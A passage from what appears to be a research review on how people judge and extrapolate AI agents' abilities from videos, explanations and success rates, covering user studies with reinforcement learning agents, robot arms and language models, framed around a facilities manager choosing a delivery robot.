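People who saw only frequent moments compared the agents' levels correctly but misjudged which needed help, while people who saw only rare moments did the opposite. A mixture of the two worked well for both questions with the same number of clips, but summaries with one clip of each of the six kinds of moment gave poor results. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people, and half of those clips showed rare or uncertain situations, which made the agents look worse than they were.

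None of the summaries seemed to give people a correct idea of where the fear-water agent needed practice. This may be partly due to the scoring, which compared people's answers with the places where each agent died. The fear-water agent refused to enter the river, so it never died there. A participant who correctly said that it needed practice at the river would have scored worse.

Participants were about as confident when a summary had misled them as when it had informed them. Their average confidence varied little between the eleven kinds of summary, and the differences were not significant overall at the researchers' 1% level. A manager who has watched a one-sided selection of clips may therefore not realize that anything is missing.

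The study is about how people sum up an agent's ability in a familiar game, not whether they can predict its performance in a changed one. The participants also thought they were watching human players, so they may have expected a player who handled the road well to manage the river too. That expectation is less reasonable for a trained agent.

### Which new situations people predict wrongly

A supplier could choose better examples by predicting where users will go wrong. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to do this. (This is Michael Lee, not the author of the thesis on policy comparison.) They assume that people infer a robot's values by watching it, and then predict that it will take the best path according to those values.

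Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. It will take two extra steps to avoid the mud, but not four. Someone who has seen it take the two-step detour can infer that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least 2 points. If this person thinks every penalty between 2 and 10 is equally likely, a four-step detour is a hard case, because only the penalties below 4, a quarter of the range, lead to the right prediction. Another two-step detour is an easy case, because every penalty the person still considers possible leads to the right prediction.

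The general measure works in the same way. Let $B$ be the set of reward weights that the person still considers possible, and let $C$ be the set of weights for which the robot's actual path is the best one. The difficulty of predicting the path is

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1}{\text{size of the overlap between } B \text{ and } C}.$$

The researchers tested this on 216 people with three grid worlds, one of them a version of the delivery task. They replaced mud and other objects with abstract shapes so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about mud. Participants learned which features affected the robot's reward but not by how much. They watched five or seven demonstrations in each world, then tried to work out the robot's best path in six new layouts. They got 86% of the easy cases right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Confidence fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation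 −0.36), so participants had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong.

Lee and colleagues also tried choosing demonstrations that would surprise a viewer, given what the viewer had probably inferred so far. Compared with an earlier method, this raised the score on hard cases from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. It made no significant difference overall, and people reported more mental effort.

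A supplier could use the difficulty measure to find the layouts a manager is most likely to misjudge, and include some in the report. But the calculation requires the robot's exact reward weights and assumes that the robot always takes the best path. The robot did so in these grid worlds, so participants had to work out its preferences rather than its weaknesses. Knowing that a robot avoids mud would not help anyone predict that it will drive into a glass door.

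### Recognising the agent's goal

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can have an excellent record, so a manager would also want to know the robot's goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving, while the fourth learned to lose a life as fast as possible.

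A hundred people answered 16 questions each, four for each kind of explanation. In each question, they saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. The last two columns of the table count the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share given with confidence | Correct among confident answers |
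|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Guessing would give 25%. The video is the closest of the four to a generalisation-based explanation, because it shows what the agent did in a similar situation. It was the only one that beat guessing for all four goals. It was also the only one that showed several seconds of behaviour, so the comparison can't separate the value of a similar situation from the value of watching the agent for longer. Towers and colleagues had developed the video method in earlier work, which is another reason to want others to repeat the result.

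With the video, confidence was a rough guide to accuracy. People were right in 31% of the answers they marked "unconfident" and 60% of those they marked "very confident". The exception was "very unconfident", which they marked on only five answers, four of them right. With the description of the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. People rated their understanding of the two explanations almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, but were nearly twice as accurate with the video, so asking them whether an explanation helped would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

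Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied 18 people who watched agents play Amidar. One group also saw how well the agent would do after small edits to the board. This group rated its display much higher as an aid to understanding the agent, but predicted the agent's performance only slightly better than the other group did.

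In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) ask researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation. Some studies still use ratings, however. In *ReShap* (2026), participants predict an agent's actions from a readable policy, but for the test of "trust calibration" they rate their trust in clips of gameplay on a five-point scale. High trust ratings are desirable only if the agent plays well enough to deserve them.

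The Ms. Pacman agents were easier to tell apart than many misdirected agents would be, because the researchers chose goals that produce visibly different behaviour. In CoinRun, for example, a viewer could not tell from a video of a similar training situation whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand wall.

### From predicting an agent to relying on it

The manager has to decide whether to buy the robot, and later when to step in. Huang and colleagues come closest to studying such decisions, because they asked people when they would take control from an agent. In one study, 72 people learned about an agent that played Pong, a simple table-tennis game, and then considered six positions in the game. Most saw a set of critical states that the researchers had put together, some with a deliberate mistake. The others learned only that the agent won 95% of its games.

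People who saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less. But when the researchers left out a critical state, as if the agent had failed to recognise its importance, trust ratings did not fall significantly. This supports the concern that a manager would not notice glass doors missing from the robot's critical states. People could also be too cautious. Almost half of those who had seen the agent handle the critical states correctly still chose to take over in a similar position.

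Another study used the two simulated driving policies that crashed about equally often, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw both policies, either in critical states, in random states or in a one-minute drive. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one. Critical states therefore helped people compare two agents in conditions like those of training, but they misled people in the four-room grid, where the agent started somewhere new.

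Even in this study, participants only said what they would do when shown a picture of a traffic situation. They did not drive the car, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A passenger in a real car has seconds to react, may have stopped paying attention after an hour without incident, and loses time by taking over unnecessarily.

These studies best measure how well a newcomer can predict an agent's behaviour in a small simulated world after watching it for a few minutes. A manager knows the building, can question the supplier and would see the robot make hundreds of deliveries, so the manager's predictions might be considerably better. Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers, who could spend time learning the task and how policies typically behave.

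People who predict a robot's behavior equally well may also rely on it to different degrees. A manager who correctly expects it to fail at glass doors might still use it on those routes if a failed delivery does little harm, or refuse to use it anywhere if a collision could injure someone. To study reliance, researchers would have to let people assign deliveries to the robot or a human porter over several weeks, and count both the failed deliveries and the porter's unnecessary trips.

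## User studies in which people are given success rates on related tasks

Instead of showing videos, a supplier can tell the facilities manager how often the robot succeeded at a similar task and let the manager work out what that means for the new building. Sheidlower and colleagues have tested this kind of explanation most directly. They gave people real success rates from robot evaluations, then asked them about tasks they had not yet seen the robot attempt.

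### Sixteen tasks and four kinds of information

The researchers collected 16 tasks from published evaluations of three robot policies called OpenVLA, Baku and MDT, all of which had learned from demonstrations. Most were kitchen chores for a robot arm, such as closing an oven door or moving a banana from the sink to the stove. The average success rate was about 66%. Before each task, participants saw an information box with up to four items:

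- the robot's estimated success rate on the requested task
- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a failure that had happened on the similar task

There are 16 combinations of these items, from an empty box to a full one. Each participant saw every combination once, each with a different task. They read the request, looked at a still image of the robot before it moved, and rated their agreement with statements about confidence, comfort and trust. Then they watched a video of an attempt, which showed a success or a failure at random, with the odds set by the real success rate. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the box.

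Three members of the laboratory, who didn't know what the study was about, chose the similar tasks. Each matched every task to the one requiring the most similar skills, and they settled disagreements by discussion. This human coding had proved more consistent than text embeddings or language models.

In the final questionnaire, 84% of participants agreed that the related-task success rate was useful for deciding whether to use the robot, compared with 79% for the estimated success rate, 71% for the related-task failure and 63% for the estimated failure. All four items made people feel better informed, the success rates more so than the failure descriptions. People were more comfortable with the idea of the robot doing a task in their home when the success rates were high, including the rate on the related task. The number of items in the box explained only about 1% of the variation in comfort,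 so the amount of information had little effect.

Only the estimate for the requested task significantly improved people's predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. This "estimate" was the real success rate, so it was more accurate than any forecast that could be counted on in practice. The researchers inferred the predictions from responses to the statement about confidence, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success and everything else, including "neutral", as predictions of failure. About two-thirds of attempts succeeded, so counting "neutral" as a prediction of failure probably lowered people's score. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, and someone who used the real rate to pick the likelier outcome would have been right about 76% of the time.

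When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its average success rate was also about 76%, so it would still fail about one time in four. Sheidlower and colleagues call this a potential miscalibration. Whether participants were overconfident is hard to judge, because the answer "strongly agree" doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

### The matched tasks were a poor guide

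The study's matches gave people little chance to predict performance on one task from a record on another, so its results are weak evidence that people can't do this. Its appendix lists every success rate and every match, and the table shows six of the matches.

| Requested task | Successes | Task matched with it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a cutting board | 5 of 5 | Push down a toaster lever | 1 of 5 |
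| Push down a toaster lever | 1 of 5 | Close an oven door | 4 of 5 |
| Put a can of soup in the refrigerator | 4 of 5 | Put a bottle of tea in the refrigerator door | 1 of 5 |
| Stack one cup on another | 4 of 10 | Lift the lid off a pan | 4 of 5 |
| Take a battery out of the sink | 7 of 10 | Lift the lid off a pan | 4 of 5 |
| Move a banana from sink to stove | 4 of 5 | Move a banana from stove to sink | 4 of 5 |

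Across all 16 tasks, the success rate on the requested task differed from the rate on its match by an average of 30 percentage points. The correlation between the two was about −0.5, so a high rate on the matched task, if anything, suggested a lower rate on the requested one. A participant who predicted success whenever the related rate was above 50% would have been right about 49% of the time, less often than one who ignored the box and always predicted success. The participants therefore weren't at fault when the related rates didn't improve their predictions. High related rates sometimes reassured them wrongly, as with the toaster lever.

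Nine of the 16 matches came from a different policy, a problem that a supplier reporting on a single robot would avoid. The change of policy doesn't fully explain the gaps, because the success rates in the other seven pairs still differed by 27 percentage points on average. The same policy put both the soup and the tea into a refrigerator. Chance must account for some of the gaps, since most of the rates come from only five attempts and have very wide confidence intervals.

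So people chose misleading records even though they were careful, judged similarity by a sensible criterion and had videos to help them. The study can't show what users would do with a related record that predicted the robot's performance well. To find out, researchers would need to test whether users can distinguish pairs of tasks on which a robot's success rates are known to be close from pairs on which they are known to differ.

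### Fourteen people beside a real robot

Sheidlower and colleagues also set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building, where it repeatedly tried to put cans of soup on a shelf. It usually succeeded but sometimes missed the can, dropped it or pushed it into the shelf. Fourteen people watched for a few minutes, read examples of the four kinds of information and rated how useful each would be.

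A large majority again rated every kind as useful. Ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds, but with 14 people only a very large difference would have been significant. These participants had more practical questions than the online participants, asking how much space the robot would take up, how fast it worked and what it might damage. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. None of them had to predict anything, so this study is only about what people want to know.

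### How people extrapolate from one task to another

Soh and colleagues studied how people extrapolate trust from one task to another, using a household robot and a simulated car. People extended trust more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the other way round. Among those who had watched the car succeed, trust ratings for an easier task differed from the rating for the observed task by an average of 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. Failures seemed to have the opposite effect, though not significantly at the researchers' 1% level. One participant reasoned that a robot that couldn't get around a stationary object wouldn't be able to follow a moving one.

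Most of the larger studies are about language models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers call the rule that people follow in making these predictions the human generalisation function, written $b(x \mid x', f)$. It gives a person's belief that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly after the person has seen its answer to $x'$.

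For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, a right answer about a television comedy is no reason to expect correct arithmetic. A small language model trained on the judgements predicted fairly well which pairs would lead people to change their estimate. Its average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

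Vafa and colleagues then used this trained model in place of people to ask which language models behave as users expect. They scored each expectation $b$ against the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

The weight $\alpha$ represents how bad a mistake is. With $\alpha = 1$, a user should rely on the model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $\alpha = 99$ only when it is more than 99% likely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, GPT-4 did best of eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it did worst, with 0.379, while a much smaller model, Alpaca, scored 0.392. The gap is small and depends on simulated beliefs. It probably arises because a strong model's many right answers make people more confident in it on questions it will get wrong.

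A better agent can produce worse results if people overestimate what it can do. Suppose the old delivery robot can handle only wooden doors, and the manager knows this and sends it on 100 deliveries through them, all successful. The new robot can also handle sliding doors, but not glass ones. The manager sees it pass through a sliding door, concludes that it can handle doors in general, and sends it on 100 deliveries through each of the three kinds. It completes 200 deliveries but fails 100 times, so if a collision costs more than a delivery is worth, the manager was better off with the old robot. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two models if one gets right everything the other does and neither is always right or always wrong.

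### Expecting all of an AI's abilities to go together

The manager's mistake about doors comes from assuming that one success reflects a general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly people make this assumption. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose the AI systems to match the human partners' accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of participants saw the real scores after every set.

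Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to analyse the scores that people expected their partners to get. Examiners use this theory to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of a test. In the simplest version, a score depends on $a - d$, where $a$ is ability and $d$ is difficulty. A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted people's estimates better than one with a single ability for everything, so people recognised that an AI system could have strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than another person's, even though the real correlations were similar.

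Feedback didn't correct this. Participants with a low-scoring AI partner at first overestimated it overall. After the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, which they had underestimated. After all 16 sets, their estimates for the separate topics were still too close to the partner's overall average.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people partly carry over their estimate of an assistant's accuracy from one task to an unrelated one. In the experiment, 240 people used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for trips and 90% for pictures. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first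 estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju regard any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because people couldn't have known that the accuracies were unrelated, and the same system was apparently doing all three jobs.

People also learned slowly within each task, changing their estimates by about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a manager expects a 60% success rate and is as confident in that estimate as if it came from four earlier deliveries. One failed delivery should lower the estimate to 48%, but a typical participant would lower it only to 54%.

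### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People also have to decide which tasks are easy, and they tend to judge this by what humans find hard. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and its errors were almost unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. Yet for every additional 10 percentage points of people who failed a problem, the 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance rated its chance of solving it about 3 points lower.

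Their expectations also fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. This makes sense for human candidates. If a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 20%, the weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. Failing an easy problem is therefore strong evidence that a student is weak, but it is poor evidence about a system that fails easy and hard problems equally often.

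Dreyfuss and Raux express the habit as a weighted average,

$$\tilde\delta^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A},$$

where $\delta^H$ is a problem's difficulty for people, $\delta^A$ is its difficulty for the AI and $\tilde\delta^A$ is how difficult someone thinks it is for the AI. With $\lambda = 0$ the person judges correctly, and with $\lambda = 1$ they judge the AI entirely by human standards.

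Another of their experiments tested whether experience corrects the error. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each choice whether the one they picked had succeeded. On easy problems the human was right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On hard ones the human was right 23% of the time and the AI still 66%, so the best policy was to use the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, but only 15% did so when the researchers presented it as a "black box". With the human-like version, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box. Each group had only about 60 people, but the result gives a supplier a reason not to market a delivery robot as human-like.

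A recent experiment qualifies these findings. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The attempts included one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents).

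The display may be part of the reason. Participants saw the attempts roughly in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, so they could easily see where the tool failed. Someone who sees a single surprising failure has no such pattern to learn from and must rely on assumptions about what is easy. If this is right, a supplier should list the robot's results in order of some visible property, such as corridor width, rather than as isolated anecdotes. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future studies vary how easy an error pattern is to learn, which would test this idea.

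People project their own preferences onto AI, as well as their sense of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, for instance about risk, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to expect the model to choose as they had. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. Similarly, a manager might assume that a robot would rather deliver a parcel late than scratch a door, as people ordinarily would, but the robot's preference depends on the rewards in its training.

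### What may apply to reinforcement learning agents

None of these systems had learned the task in question by reinforcement learning. Sheidlower and colleagues' robot policies had learned from demonstrations. Soh and colleagues programmed their robots' successes and failures, Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant, and Anthis and colleagues set in advance how many errors their drawing tool would make and on which diagrams. The other experiments were about language models. What the experiments show about how people reason is the most likely to carry over to reinforcement learning agents. For example, a manager who hears that a robot crossed a crowded lobby will probably expect it to handle an empty corridor with a glass door at the end, because a person who can do the first can do the second.

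People who assume that a robot's abilities rise and fall together will predict its performance well if they are right, but tests of trained agents give little reason to expect them to be. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot policy succeeded more often as distraction from other objects became more severe. The performance of Amidar agents collapsed on a slightly emptier board.

People's high expectations of AI are less likely to extend to robots. In the trivia experiment, participants without feedback expected the AI system to beat their own score by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8, but people already associate recalling facts with computers. They may expect less of a machine that has to get through a door. They may also generalise less widely about robots, since in the household study trust in a robot's ability to fetch objects carried over only weakly to its ability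 to move around a room. Narrower generalisation would not prevent mistakes within a category of tasks, and a manager probably puts all office deliveries in the same category.

### The information that users ask for

After the 16 tasks, Sheidlower and colleagues asked participants what else would help them. The most common request, from 38 people, was for more of the same kinds of information. Many also wanted to know about failures, the conditions in which the robot had worked, and how difficult the task was for it.

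Failure descriptions did not raise comfort or significantly improve predictions in the study. This is weak evidence against them, because the study scored predictions only on whether people foresaw success or failure. Descriptions are more useful for deciding where to stand and what to move out of the way, which the study did not measure. Descriptions from a related task can still mislead. The policy failed with the soup by gripping the can and then stopping, but with the tea it reached for the wrong object, so a user who knew only about the soup would have watched for the wrong problem.

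Participants also asked about the robot's record in different surroundings and how it copes with unexpected obstacles. Reporting results by condition would answer some of these questions, but the trivia experiment suggests that people may not make full use of the breakdown. If the manager reads that the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 layouts overall and in 2 of 4 with glass doors, the overall rate may raise their expectations for glass doors. A supplier who knows that the building has glass doors should put that result first and might leave out the total. Biswas and colleagues recommend a separate reliability indicator for each kind of task and a statement of how many results the user has seen. None of these studies tested whether such displays improve predictions.

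Nineteen participants said that their use of related results depended on how similar the tasks were, and one said they would ignore a poor match and go with "my gut". The coders had chosen the closest match they could find for every task, so labelling the matches by similarity, for example as "very similar", would have encouraged people to rely on misleading rates.

It would be more useful to tell the manager how well this kind of match has predicted the robot's results before. For the 16 kitchen tasks, the statement would have been "Success rates on tasks matched in this way differed by 30 points on average." A supplier can calculate that figure by matching tasks or buildings it has already tested in pairs and comparing the results. The figure would give the manager a reason to discount the record when the matches are poor, without requiring anyone to agree on what similarity means.

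Thirteen participants asked for the simpler option of seeing the robot's real results on the task they had requested, and eight wanted to watch it try several times. The manager can likewise ask for a supervised trial in the building, on a route that includes the glass doors.
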